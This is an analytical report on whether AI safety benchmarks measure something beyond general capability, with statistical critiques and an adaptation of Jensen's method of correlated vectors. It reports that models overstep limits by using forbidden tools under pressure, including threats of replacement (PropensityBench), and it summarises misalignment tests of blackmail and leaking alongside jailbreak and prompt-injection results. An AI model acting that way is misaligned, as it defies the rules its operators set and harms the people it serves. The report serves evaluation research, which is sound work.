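Ren and colleagues argue that people are bad at guessing which safety benchmarks depend on capability. One of their examples is adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail. One can argue that this is separate from capability, because securing a computer program against malformed input doesn't make the program faster, or that it is a form of capability, because a model that copes with strange inputs has learned to generalise. Both arguments apply to every robustness benchmark, yet the measured correlations with capability ranged from strongly positive to moderately negative. Ren and colleagues also warn of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things differ because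 they have different names.

They also argue that if a safety problem shrinks whenever companies train larger models, safety specialists can leave it to the companies and work on problems that scale doesn't solve. They want developers to claim safety progress only when safety improves more than gains in general capability alone would produce.

A simpler safeguard would be a norm of comparing safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues reply that developers ignore such norms. For example, some questions in the bias benchmark BBQ come with a passage that states the answer. BBQ's creators included these as a contrast to questions where the passage leaves the answer open, but Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a measure of safety.

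### Results for the models of 2024

Developers have since replaced the 26 chat models with a newer generation. The table also includes the 27 base models, which matter later in the report because they weren't trained to refuse requests.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.70 |
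| ANLI | Judging inferences chosen to fool earlier models | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| BBQ, answer in the passage | Finding the stated answer | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BBQ, answer not in the passage | Saying that one cannot tell | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Not complying with harmful requests | −0.31 | −0.79 |
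| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.89 | −0.91 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the benchmarks they examined were closely linked to general capability or training compute. QuALITY, a reading test, is the clearest case. Researchers had used it to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check, but its scores correlate with general capability as closely as those of any capability benchmark.

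The two BBQ rows, both drawn from the same social-bias benchmark, show how much the correlation with capability can depend on the choice of questions. In one set, the passage gives the answer, so a model only needs to read well. In the other, it doesn't, and the more capable chat models tended to do slightly worse and the more capable base models slightly better.

TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depended on how answers were scored. In one version, models wrote their own answers and another model judged them. Among chat models, the correlation was 0.33 when the judge considered only truth and 0.73 when answers also had to be informative. A model that replies "I have no comment" says nothing false, so weak models can score well when only truth counts.

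### Two ways to score calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, and the algebra shows clearly why they differ.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. For the answer that the model picks, the score splits into two terms, each averaged over the model's levels of confidence:

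Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy moves from 50% towards 100%, regardless of how well calibrated the model is. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first term alone. Three invented models, each of which gives the same confidence on every question, illustrate this. Lower is better on both measures.

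| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Model Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Model Z | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Across models, the Brier score mostly measures accuracy. Model Z gives every answer 100% confidence and gets 15% wrong, while model Y is perfectly calibrated, yet the Brier score ranks Z higher because Z answers more questions correctly. Among the chat models, Brier scores on MMLU had a 0.96 correlation with MMLU accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for RMS calibration error (both oriented so that higher is better). For vision models, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.15. The Brier score can work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy may hardly change.

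These correlations are with accuracy on the same questions, not with the capability score, so they shouldn't be listed with the rest. The correlation for RMS error also varies. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it was 0.48, above Ren and colleagues' cutoff for a low correlation. RMS error has a clear advantage over the Brier score, but it is less clearly independent of accuracy.

### Attacks and dangerous knowledge

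Like capability benchmarks, older robustness benchmarks correlated with general capability. AdvGLUE takes questions from GLUE, a set of language tests, and adds typos, paraphrases and other distortions. These distortions did not lower the correlation with capability, which was 0.66 for AdvGLUE and 0.62 for the original GLUE questions.

The result was different for jailbreaks, where more capable chat models were, if anything, slightly more vulnerable. Ren and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak, using harmful requests from HarmBench. Resistance correlated with capability at −0.31 for human-written prompts, −0.43 for prompts that an attacking model refined step by step, and −0.28 for strings of characters that an algorithm optimised.

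Among base models, the same three correlations were −0.79, −0.79 and −0.62. Ren and colleagues write that their results generally don't change markedly with base models, but these three do. This is probably because base models aren't trained to refuse, so whether they produce harmful material depends largely on whether they can. Chat models have some refusal training, but its amount and form differ between developers, which weakens the link with capability.

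Among chat models, the correlations between capability and scores in the three fields that WMDP covers lay between −0.81 and −0.88. Ren and colleagues count such benchmarks as not prone to safetywashing, which is right for their purpose, because no company can advertise a more capable model as safer on WMDP. But capability could still explain a gap between two groups of models, because a correlation of −0.88 links a score to capability just as closely as one of +0.88. The sign shows only which group capability would favour, so a company whose models do badly on WMDP may simply have more knowledgeable models.

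### When the scoring rule or the sample changes

Wang and colleagues ran benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models, and their results show that a correlation with capability can be fragile.

R-Judge's official metric is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Its correlation with MMLU was 0.76 using F1 but 0.16 using specificity, the share of harmless records that the model labels safe. Both metrics were calculated from the same answers, so whether R-Judge counts as a capability test depends on the metric.

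Recall alone had a correlation of 0.40 with MMLU, compared with 0.71 for balanced accuracy. A model that readily labels records unsafe gains recall but loses specificity. Balanced accuracy averages the two, which largely cancels the effect of that tendency and leaves the model's skill in telling harmful records from harmless ones. This skill seems to follow capability closely, while the tendency to label records unsafe follows it much less.

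A program that answers "unsafe" every time can also get a higher F1 than a model that can partly tell safe records from unsafe ones. The program's recall is 1, and its precision is 0.527 because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell the two kinds of record apart to some degree.

The correlations depended as much on the choice of models as on the choice of metric. Across the first nine models that Wang and colleagues tested, specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, but across twenty it had the correlation of 0.16 given above. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared with more models. Across seven models, those with higher specificity on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm (a correlation of −0.64), but across eighteen the correlation was 0.02.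 When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven models from the eighteen, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

The correlation between capability and behavior in the misalignment scenarios, which are fictional tests of blackmail and leaking, also weakened with more models. On 21 models, more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When Wang and colleagues added newer models, bringing the total to 40, the correlation was −0.16. The 95% intervals were −0.85 to 0.09 and −0.54 to 0.22, so neither sample rules out zero. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 on 21 models to 0.34 on 41. The data don't show, in either case, whether newer models really differ from older ones or whether chance moved the estimate.

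### Misbehaviour under pressure

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate what a model is inclined to do from what it can do. In each of 979 scenarios, a model gets a task and two tools that could complete it. One tool is safe, while the instructions forbid the other and describe the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, which the model learns is not its fault. A series of messages then puts the model under growing pressure, for example with a closer deadline or a threat to replace it. The score is the share of runs in which the model uses the forbidden tool. Both tools are easy to use, so a weak model can't look safe just by failing to operate the forbidden one.

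Among twelve models, the share ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models acknowledged in over 99% of cases that the tool was off limits, so a test of what they knew about the rules would have shown almost no difference between them.

Sehwag and colleagues compared these scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that safety under pressure is largely separate from general capability. But their paper associates higher ratings with safety in one place and with misbehaviour in another, so the sign of the correlation is unclear. With twelve models, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% interval from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the data are compatible with no relation or a moderate one in either direction.

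Noise in the scores is a less likely explanation for the weak result, because repeated runs differed by only about a percentage point. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, every model used it more often, but the order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the published scores under the two names. Some of this consistent difference between models is associated with the developer. Google's three models all scored between 68% and 79%, and OpenAI's four between 10% and 46%. But the developer doesn't explain all of it, since one of the two Qwen models scored 23% and the other 75%.

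### What can produce a low correlation

Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality. The correlation may be low because the benchmark measures something other than capability, but it can also be low for at least five other reasons.

Random error in the safety scores can weaken their correlation with capability. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the scores' reliability, which is the share of their variance that would reappear if someone repeated the test with similar items. A true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4 if the reliability is 0.25. Wang and colleagues checked for this by splitting each benchmark's items into halves and comparing the results. For most of their benchmarks the estimated reliability was 0.96 or more, so error from the choice of items can't have weakened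 those correlations much. For the misalignment scenarios it was only 0.70, which suggests that the correlation of −0.44 across 21 models would have been about −0.53 with perfectly reliable scores.

A narrow range of models also lowers the correlation. If the relation is linear with constant scatter, a correlation of 0.8 across a wide range of models falls to 0.55 among models with half the spread in capability and to 0.32 among those with a quarter of it. Ren and colleagues used chat models with 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters. Repeating their test on only this year's leading models would probably give lower correlations, even if the benchmarks had not changed.

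The correlations are also imprecise because there are few models. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40, the upper limit for "low", has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, so the true value could be almost zero or match the average correlation between capability benchmarks. Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent when eight of the 26 chat models were different sizes of Qwen-1.5.

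Weak models can distort the scoring, too. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran safety benchmarks on 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. Another language model judged the answers, giving 1 for safe, 0 for harmful and 0.5 for ambiguous or irrelevant. On HarmBench, it marked 55% of the answers from a subset of 16 models as ambiguous. Answers that were less fluent or strayed from the prompt were more likely to be marked this way, so these marks partly reflected a lack of capability.

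How the analyst treats these half marks can decide the sign of the correlation. Suppose a weak model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests and answers the other 80 with gibberish, while a stronger model refuses 50 and complies with 50. The stronger model scores 0.50 under any rule, but the weak model scores 0.20 if gibberish earns no marks, 0.60 if it earns half marks and 1.00 if it earns full marks. Shaik and colleagues tried several such rules on HarmBench, and a model's rank among the 16 varied by more than seven places on average. On a simpler set of prompts, where only 6% of answers were ambiguous, ranks varied by less than one place on average.

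Benchmarks for agents have the same problem. On InjecAgent, which tests resistance to instructions planted in data, Llama-3.1-8B gave usable output on only 116 of 300 items. Wang and colleagues calculated its robustness as 0.32 on those items. Across all 300, it is 0.12 if unusable outputs count as successful attacks and 0.74 if they count as safe.

Finally, capability can affect a safety score in two opposite ways that cancel out. A more capable model may recognise and refuse harmful tasks more often, but it may also be better at completing the ones it accepts. On AgentHarm, which scores a failed attempt as safe, the first effect raises the score and the second lowers it. The correlation between capability and the score could therefore be near zero even if both effects are large.

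To check whether a benchmark measures anything besides capability, an analyst can compare it with a separate test of the same behaviour. Wang and colleagues took AgentHarm scores and a set of jailbreak scores from a different test and subtracted the part of each that capability predicted. The remainders had a correlation of 0.72, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 from resampling developers. Noise in one test would not be correlated with noise in the other, so AgentHarm seems to measure something real besides capability. The finding is narrow because both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests. It is also uncertain, because two models had no usable AgentHarm results, and including them could have widened the interval enough to include zero.

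### What can produce a high correlation

A high correlation is consistent with the content, causal and developer readings. The main objection to the test is based on the developer reading, that companies with capable models also do more safety training. More capable models usually come out later and from richer companies, which have had more safety research to draw on.

A developer's budget could account for even the highest correlations. Suppose that budget has a correlation of 0.9 with models' capability and 0.9 with their safety scores, and that capability has no effect on safety. Capability and safety scores would then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, the same as for TruthfulQA.

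In the study by Ren and colleagues, some safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability even among base models, which had not yet been trained for safety and helpfulness. The correlations were 0.70 for ETHICS and TruthfulQA, and 0.84 for BBQ questions with the answer in the passage. If the later training had produced the high correlations, they should have disappeared among base models, so the content reading is by far the most plausible for these benchmarks. This check is only partial, because developers also choose the text their base models are trained on, and better-funded developers may choose it more carefully.

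The objection is stronger for jailbreaks, where the correlation changed from −0.79 among base models to −0.31 among chat models, so the later training clearly affected it. If developers had trained their most capable models much harder against jailbreaks, the correlation could have become positive without any change in the benchmark or in the effect of capability. The capability correlation therefore depends on the particular collection of models as well as on the benchmark.

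Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend reassessing the correlations regularly as developers adopt new training methods. They also regard it as a success if a widely used safety method makes safety rise with scale, because researchers can then move to other problems. That is a fair answer for deciding what to study next, but it doesn't help explain why one company's models score as safer than another's. The same correlation could appear because scale itself made models safer or because larger models also received more safety training.

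Correlations within a single developer's models help to separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues found that these correlations were small on average but varied widely between developers. For resistance to jailbreaks, the correlation with capability was 0.64 among eight OpenAI models and 0.67 among five Anthropic models, but −0.40 for each of Meta, Google and Mistral, with four models apiece. In the misalignment scenarios, it was 0.59 for OpenAI, 0.71 for Anthropic and −1.00 for Mistral. With only four models, chance alone would produce a correlation of exactly −1 once in 24 tries.

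Equally capable models can have very different safety scores even when the correlation with capability is very high. The correlation for ETHICS among chat models is 0.82, so capability accounts for 0.82² = 67% of the variance in safety scores if the relation is roughly linear. The remaining 33% corresponds to a standard deviation 0.57 times the benchmark's own, so two models with identical capability scores would typically differ by 0.57 × √2 = 0.8 of the benchmark's standard deviations. Differences due to random quirks of individual models mostly average out when an analyst compares two large groups, but differences due to something one company does to all its models don't, so that company's safety gap can be large even on a benchmark that correlates closely with capability.

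## Running the method of correlated vectors on a gap between two groups of models

The method of correlated vectors uses the way the gap between two companies varies across benchmarks. A capability correlation doesn't measure this variation because it covers one benchmark at a time.

### Jensen's procedure

*The g Factor* (Jensen, 1998) gives the rules in full. Both groups take the same tests, and the analyst extracts a general factor from each group's scores separately. Jensen ruled out combining the groups at this stage.

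The analyst next checks that the two groups' loadings are similar, using the congruence coefficient. For two lists of loadings a and b, it is:

congruence = sum of (a × b) / √(sum of a² × sum of b²)

Jensen required a congruence coefficient above 0.95. Below that, the factor may not be the same in both groups, and the analyst should stop. The check is easy to pass when all the loadings are positive. If three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in one group and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the other, the congruence is 1.90 / 1.94 = 0.98, even though the order of the loadings is reversed.

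The last steps are to standardise the gap on each test and to correlate the gaps with the loadings.

Jensen also required a correction for reliability, because random error shrinks a test's loading and its gap by the same proportion. Suppose three tests all have a true loading of 0.8 and a true gap of 1, but reliabilities of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. Multiplying by the square roots of the reliabilities gives observed loadings of 0.72, 0.64 and 0.56 and observed gaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The vector correlation is 1 solely because the tests differ in measurement error. The analyst can divide each loading and gap by the square root of the test's reliability, or use a partial correlation that holds reliability constant.

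The samples should also be large, representative and not selected for ability. There should be enough tests to give a stable factor, and they should be varied enough to have clearly different loadings. The analyst should drop any test known to be biased between the groups.

### The figure of 0.63

In Jensen's US data, which covered 149 tests from fifteen samples, the correlation between loadings and gaps was 0.60, or 0.63 with reliability held constant. The 0.63 is a single correlation across the pooled list of tests, although later papers, including the one by Dolan and colleagues, describe it as an average. When Jensen calculated the correlation separately in sixteen studies, the average was 0.59 before correcting for reliability and 0.62 after.

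Jensen rejected the strong form of Spearman's hypothesis on these data. Tests of spatial visualisation regularly showed larger gaps than their loadings predicted, and tests of short-term memory showed smaller ones, so g could not be the only source of the gaps. But these departures seemed small to him. In nine sets of tests, g accounted on average for over four times as much of the variance between the groups as the three largest other factors combined. This result and the consistently positive vector correlations persuaded him that the weak form was true.

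A correlation of 0.63 leaves about 60% of the variance in the gaps unexplained. Jensen attributed much of this to conditions that weaken the correlation, such as the narrow range of loadings in most sets of tests and sampling error in both lists. For one children's intelligence test, the WISC-R, correcting for sampling error raised the vector correlation from 0.61 to 0.74. The correction is reasonable, but 0.74 is still well short of 1. The weak form also looks less secure because Dolan and colleagues report that when researchers fitted full statistical models to two of the US data sets, models with and without g fitted about equally well.

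### The case for the method

The best argument for the method is that it tests a real prediction. Under measurement invariance, the strong form implies that the gaps are exactly proportional to the loadings, as the one-factor equation showed. A vector correlation near zero would therefore count against the strong form if the loadings were accurate and varied enough.

Arithmetic doesn't guarantee the result either, contrary to what some critics have claimed. Jensen points out that correlations computed within a group contain no information about the group's mean scores, so loadings extracted from them can't determine the gaps. The method also sometimes gives negative correlations. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Sarraf (2025), in *The Reversal of Spearman's Hypothesis in Incarcerated Populations*, cite such correlations for the score gains that follow educational programmes such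 as Head Start.

The method also requires only summary statistics, namely the correlations between tests, the group means, the standard deviations and preferably the reliabilities. Jensen could therefore reuse studies done for other purposes, without access to anyone's individual scores. This advantage matters less for AI, since leaderboards usually publish every model's score and an analyst can often fit a fuller statistical model to the same data.

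However, a high correlation doesn't imply the strong form, because other patterns of group differences can also produce one. Wicherts (2017) writes in *Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* that a good test would give a value close to 1 when g is the only source of the gap, and a value close to zero or below when it is not. The method also assumes measurement invariance. Woodley of Menie and colleagues, who use the method themselves, concede that it can't show whether invariance holds.

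### From people and subtests to models and benchmarks

To apply the method to AI, an analyst replaces people with models and mental tests with benchmarks. The groups could be models from two developers, models released before and after some date, or models trained in two ways.

No one appears to have published a study applying the method to language models. Researchers have concentrated on the general factor itself. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, for example, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models and found a factor that explained 66% of the variance, but factor analysis alone does not show why two groups of models score differently.

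The most obvious difficulty is that there are too few models. Jensen's first eleven data sets had about 3,700 test-takers each on average. A loading of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.55 with 1,000 test-takers, but −0.10 to 0.83 with twelve models. Few developers have released even twelve models that anyone has tested on the same benchmarks. If a group has fewer models than benchmarks, many forms of factor analysis can't be run on it.

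Evaluators also tend to test the leading models of the moment, so the sample is selected for ability, which Jensen warned against. Grouping models by developer can add another problem, because one company's models may share a profile of strengths and weaknesses. Epoch AI calls the second dimension in its benchmark data "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. If a dimension like that separates two developers, some of the gaps between them will come from it rather than from general capability.

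The analyst also has to make several choices that can change the result:

- **Loadings.** They can come from a factor analysis or from correlations with a single capability benchmark, and from either group or an average of the two. Jensen averaged two groups' loadings by taking the square root of the mean of their squares. That works for mental tests, whose loadings are nearly always positive, but it would turn a safety benchmark's negative loading into a positive one.
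- **Benchmarks.** Capability benchmarks alone may have loadings too similar to be useful, but each evaluator will add different safety benchmarks.
- **Standard deviation.** The two groups may differ greatly in spread, so the size of a standardised gap depends on whose standard deviation the analyst divides by. Jensen combined the two groups' variances, weighting each by the size of the group.

### OpenAI's six models against twelve others

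Wang and colleagues' panel of eighteen models is large enough to show how the calculation works but too small for a serious test. Each safety score's correlation with provider-reported GPQA scores stands in for its loading.

This shortcut breaks Jensen's rule against combining the groups, because the loadings in the second column are computed from all eighteen models. The next two columns give the same correlations computed separately within each group.

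| Safety score | Loading, all 18 | Loading, OpenAI (6) | Loading, others (12) | Gap | Gap divided by loading (all 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.41 | −0.61 | 0.25 | 1.34 | 3.3 |
| AgentHarm safety | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.06 | −0.35 | −2.2 |

The average loading across all eighteen models is 0.41 and the average gap is 0.58. For each score, the analyst multiplies the loading's distance from its average by the gap's distance from its average. The four products are about 0.01, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.24, which add up to 0.25. The analyst then divides this sum by 0.40, the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances, to get a vector correlation of 0.63.

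By coincidence, Jensen found the same figure. The rest of the table gives little support for the conclusion that OpenAI's lead in safety mainly reflects general capability, though someone who looked only at this figure might report that it does.

If capability were the only source of the gaps, each gap divided by its loading would equal OpenAI's lead on the capability factor. The actual ratios range from −2.2 to 3.3. AgentHarm's loading is slightly positive, so OpenAI's more capable models should score a little higher on it than the others, but they score lower. AgentHarm also accounts for nearly all of the vector correlation, because it has both the lowest loading and the lowest gap.

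The data fail Jensen's check on the loadings because the congruence between the two groups is 0.38, far below the required 0.95. By Jensen's rules, the analysis should have ended before anyone correlated the gaps with the loadings. OpenAI's six models are too few to estimate a loading, so the failure doesn't prove that capability affects safety scores differently at OpenAI. For example, InjecAgent's loading of −0.61 among OpenAI's models comes from scores that all lie between 0.87 and 0.94.

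Other reasonable choices give very different answers:

| Change to the calculation | Vector correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.63 |
| Correlate ranks instead of values | 0.20 |
| Divide the gaps by the other developers' standard deviations | 0.67 |
| Divide the gaps by OpenAI's standard deviations | 0.12 |
| Compute the loadings within groups and combine them | −0.18 |

The choice of standard deviation matters so much because of InjecAgent. OpenAI's models score almost the same on it, while the other developers' scores range from 0.31 to 0.92. The same raw gap is therefore 9.5 standard deviations if we use OpenAI's standard deviation, but only 1.1 if we use the other developers'. In the last row, which is closest to what Jensen prescribed, the positive relation disappears.

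The choice of capability measure adds more uncertainty. R-Judge specificity has a loading of 0.49 in the calculation above, but when Wang and colleagues ran GPQA themselves under a uniform procedure, specificity had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with the new scores across twenty models.

### How many benchmarks a test needs

The sample size of a vector correlation is the number of tests, so with only a few benchmarks the correlation must be very high to be statistically significant. The table gives the smallest correlation that is significant at the usual 5% level (two-sided).

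| Number of benchmarks | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With four benchmarks, a correlation of 0.63 is far from statistically significant. If loadings and gaps were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, so one at least as far from zero as 0.63 would occur 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.84 to 0.99, which covers almost the whole possible range.

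Jensen preferred to test significance with ranks, because nobody knows how loadings and gaps are distributed across all possible tests. With only four benchmarks, a rank test can't reach significance at the usual 5% level. There are 24 ways to order four gaps. One matches the order of the loadings and one reverses it, so even a perfect correlation would have a 2 in 24, or 8%, probability of arising by chance.

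The correlation is still very uncertain with larger sets of tests. Woodley of Menie and colleagues illustrate the method with eleven of Jensen's tests, which give a correlation of 0.67 with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.90. If the true correlation were 0.63, an analyst would need about 17 independent benchmarks for an 80% chance of a significant result.

Independence is hard to achieve. Two of the four scores in the OpenAI example are different summaries of the same answers to R-Judge, so the example has fewer than four independent data points. Near-copies can also make a weak result look significant. Suppose that six benchmarks give a vector correlation of 0.75, below the 0.81 needed for significance. If the analyst splits each benchmark into two similar halves and counts twelve, the correlation will hardly change, but the threshold will fall to 0.58.

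The roughly thirty safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues collected would have the same problem. They include three kinds of jailbreak tried on the same harmful requests, and three subject areas from a single test of dangerous knowledge. An analyst could average each set of related benchmarks into one score before correlating, which would leave fewer data points but give a more accurate threshold.

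## How the grouping, the pooling and the scoring direction can force a positive result

Peter Schönemann, a psychometrician at Purdue University, argued that the correlation between loadings and gaps was close to a tautology, and that Jensen's positive results therefore gave no information about the groups. In *Famous Artifacts* (1997), he reported that the same pattern appears with measures unrelated to ability, such as the number of toys and books a child has. He also argued that it appears with any moderately correlated random numbers once the sample is split into high and low scorers.

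The toys and books example is the weaker of the two. Richer families probably buy more of both, so wealth could act as a general factor, and the richer group would lead most on the items that depend most on wealth. The vector correlation would then reflect a real general factor, and the only mistake would be to call it g. Random numbers are more of a problem for the method because they don't measure anything, so any positive result must come from the procedure.

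Schönemann also predicted that when the groups differ greatly in size, the vector correlation will be higher when computed with the larger group's loadings. He found this in simulated and real data, including Jensen's. But this is weak evidence of a tautology, because loadings from a larger sample contain less random error and would correlate more strongly with the gaps even if g had produced the gaps.

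### Loadings from a pooled sample

The simplest way to force a positive result is to extract the factor from both groups together. Suppose group A makes up a share p of the pooled sample and group B a share q, so that p + q = 1. On any benchmark, A's mean lies q × gap above the pooled mean, and B's lies p × gap below it. For two benchmarks j and k, the group means therefore add this much to the covariance:

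p × (q × gap j) × (q × gap k) + q × (p × gap j) × (p × gap k) = pq × gap j × gap k

The full result is:

total covariance = within-group covariance + pq × gap j × gap k

In matrix notation, the last term is pq times a table of the products of every pair of gaps (the gap vector times its transpose). The loadings come from the total covariance, so they depend on the gaps they are later correlated with. The effect is largest when the groups are equal in size, since pq is then 0.25, compared with 0.22 when one group has a third of the models and 0.09 when it has a tenth.

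In the extreme case, the benchmarks are uncorrelated within each group. An example is four such benchmarks and two equal groups, where each benchmark has a within-group variance of 1 and the gaps are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. In the pooled sample, the covariance is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.03 for the first two benchmarks and 0.25 × 1.0 × 1.4 = 0.35 for the last two.

With weights whose squares add up to 1, the variance of any weighted sum of these four benchmarks is:

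1 + 0.25 × (sum of weight × gap)²

The first principal component has the largest possible variance, so its weights are proportional to the gaps. The squared bracket is then the sum of the squared gaps, 3.36, and the component's variance is 1 + 0.84 = 1.84, or 38% of the total variance of 4.84. Its loadings are also proportional to the gaps, so the vector correlation is 1, even though neither group has a general factor.

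Analysts usually standardise the pooled scores first, but that only slightly weakens the artefact. The first component then gives a vector correlation of 0.93, and a one-factor model gives more than 0.99. The one-factor model also fits perfectly, because each pooled correlation is the product of two numbers, one for each benchmark. A good fit index therefore doesn't rule out the artefact, because the factor in the model is membership of group A.

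When benchmarks correlate within groups, as real ones do, pooling distorts the result but does not fully determine it. Suppose four benchmarks have within-group loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and the gaps between groups grow as the loadings fall. The table compares the vector correlation based on those loadings with the one based on the first component of the standardised pooled scores, again for two equal groups.

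| Gaps | Within-group loadings | Pooled loadings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 | −1.00 | −0.69 |
| 0.4, 1.2, 2.0, 2.8 | −1.00 | +0.64 |

Pooling hides part of the disagreement between loadings and gaps when the gaps are moderate, and it reverses the sign of their correlation when the gaps are twice as large. Gaps of two or three standard deviations would be extraordinary between groups of people, but they are easy to find between generations of AI models. The same formula gives the correlation in the earlier example of coding and law scores. The group means add 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 to the covariance, so the correlation is 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69.

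The leak also occurs when the analyst uses a single capability benchmark instead of a factor. In the comparison of OpenAI's six models with twelve others, about 70% of InjecAgent's covariance with GPQA comes from the difference between the two groups' means. InjecAgent's loading of 0.41 therefore largely reflects the OpenAI models' lead on both benchmarks. This helps explain why the vector correlation fell from 0.63 to −0.18 when the loadings were calculated within the groups.

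Jensen's rule against combining the groups prevents all of this, but it is easy to break by accident. A peer reviewer wrote the simulations in *Subgroup mean differences* after repeatedly receiving papers that applied factor or component analysis to samples whose subgroups probably had quite different means. AI researchers nearly always extract a capability factor from all the models they have. This is reasonable for ranking the models but not for explaining a gap between two groups of them.

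### Groups formed by capability

Schönemann's result with random numbers depends on how the groups are formed. Psychologists sometimes divide a continuous score into groups and compare the highest with the lowest. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) call this the extreme groups approach, and give the example of a researcher who selects the most and least extraverted quarters of a sample and observes only those people in conversation. An evaluator who compares frontier models with small ones does something similar.

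Suppose an analyst splits models at the median capability score and the scores are normally distributed. The average of the upper half is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, and the average of the lower half is 0.8 below, so the halves differ by 1.6. If a benchmark has a correlation of r with capability and the relation is linear, its expected score rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of capability. The gap is therefore:

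gap in total standard deviations = 1.6 × r

Each gap is measured in standard deviations of its benchmark's scores across all the models together. Every gap is then the same multiple of its benchmark's correlation with capability, so the vector correlation must be 1, apart from sampling error. Comparing the top quarter with the bottom quarter raises the multiple to about 2.5 but leaves the vector correlation at 1.

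The results for the eighteen models from Wang and colleagues are roughly what this formula predicts. Splitting the models at the median GPQA score puts o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and six others in the upper half. The loadings are the same correlations with GPQA as before, computed from all eighteen models.

| Safety score | Loading | 1.6 × loading | Actual gap, in total standard deviations |
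|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| InjecAgent robustness | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| AgentHarm safety | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.08 |

The vector correlation for the median split is 0.95, about the level needed for statistical significance with four benchmarks. Removing AgentHarm lowers it only to 0.93, whereas the OpenAI correlation drops from 0.63 to −0.87. But the analyst formed the groups by capability, so both columns of numbers describe, in different ways, how each safety score relates to GPQA. The 0.95 is therefore not strong evidence that capability explains the safety gap.

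Computing the loadings within the halves doesn't solve this problem in principle. Within each half, the standard deviation of capability falls from 1 to 0.6. The loading becomes 0.6 × r divided by the benchmark's standard deviation within the halves, and the standardised gap becomes 1.6 × r divided by the same number. Their ratio is about 2.6 for every benchmark, so the vector correlation is still 1. The strong form of the hypothesis is true in this case because the split made the groups differ only in capability and what goes with it.

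This may not show up in small samples. In the eighteen-model panel, loadings computed within the halves give a vector correlation of only 0.25, mainly because AgentHarm's loading rises to 0.31 while its gap stays near zero. That rise could easily be noise, since each half has only nine models, or AgentHarm may not be linearly related to GPQA.

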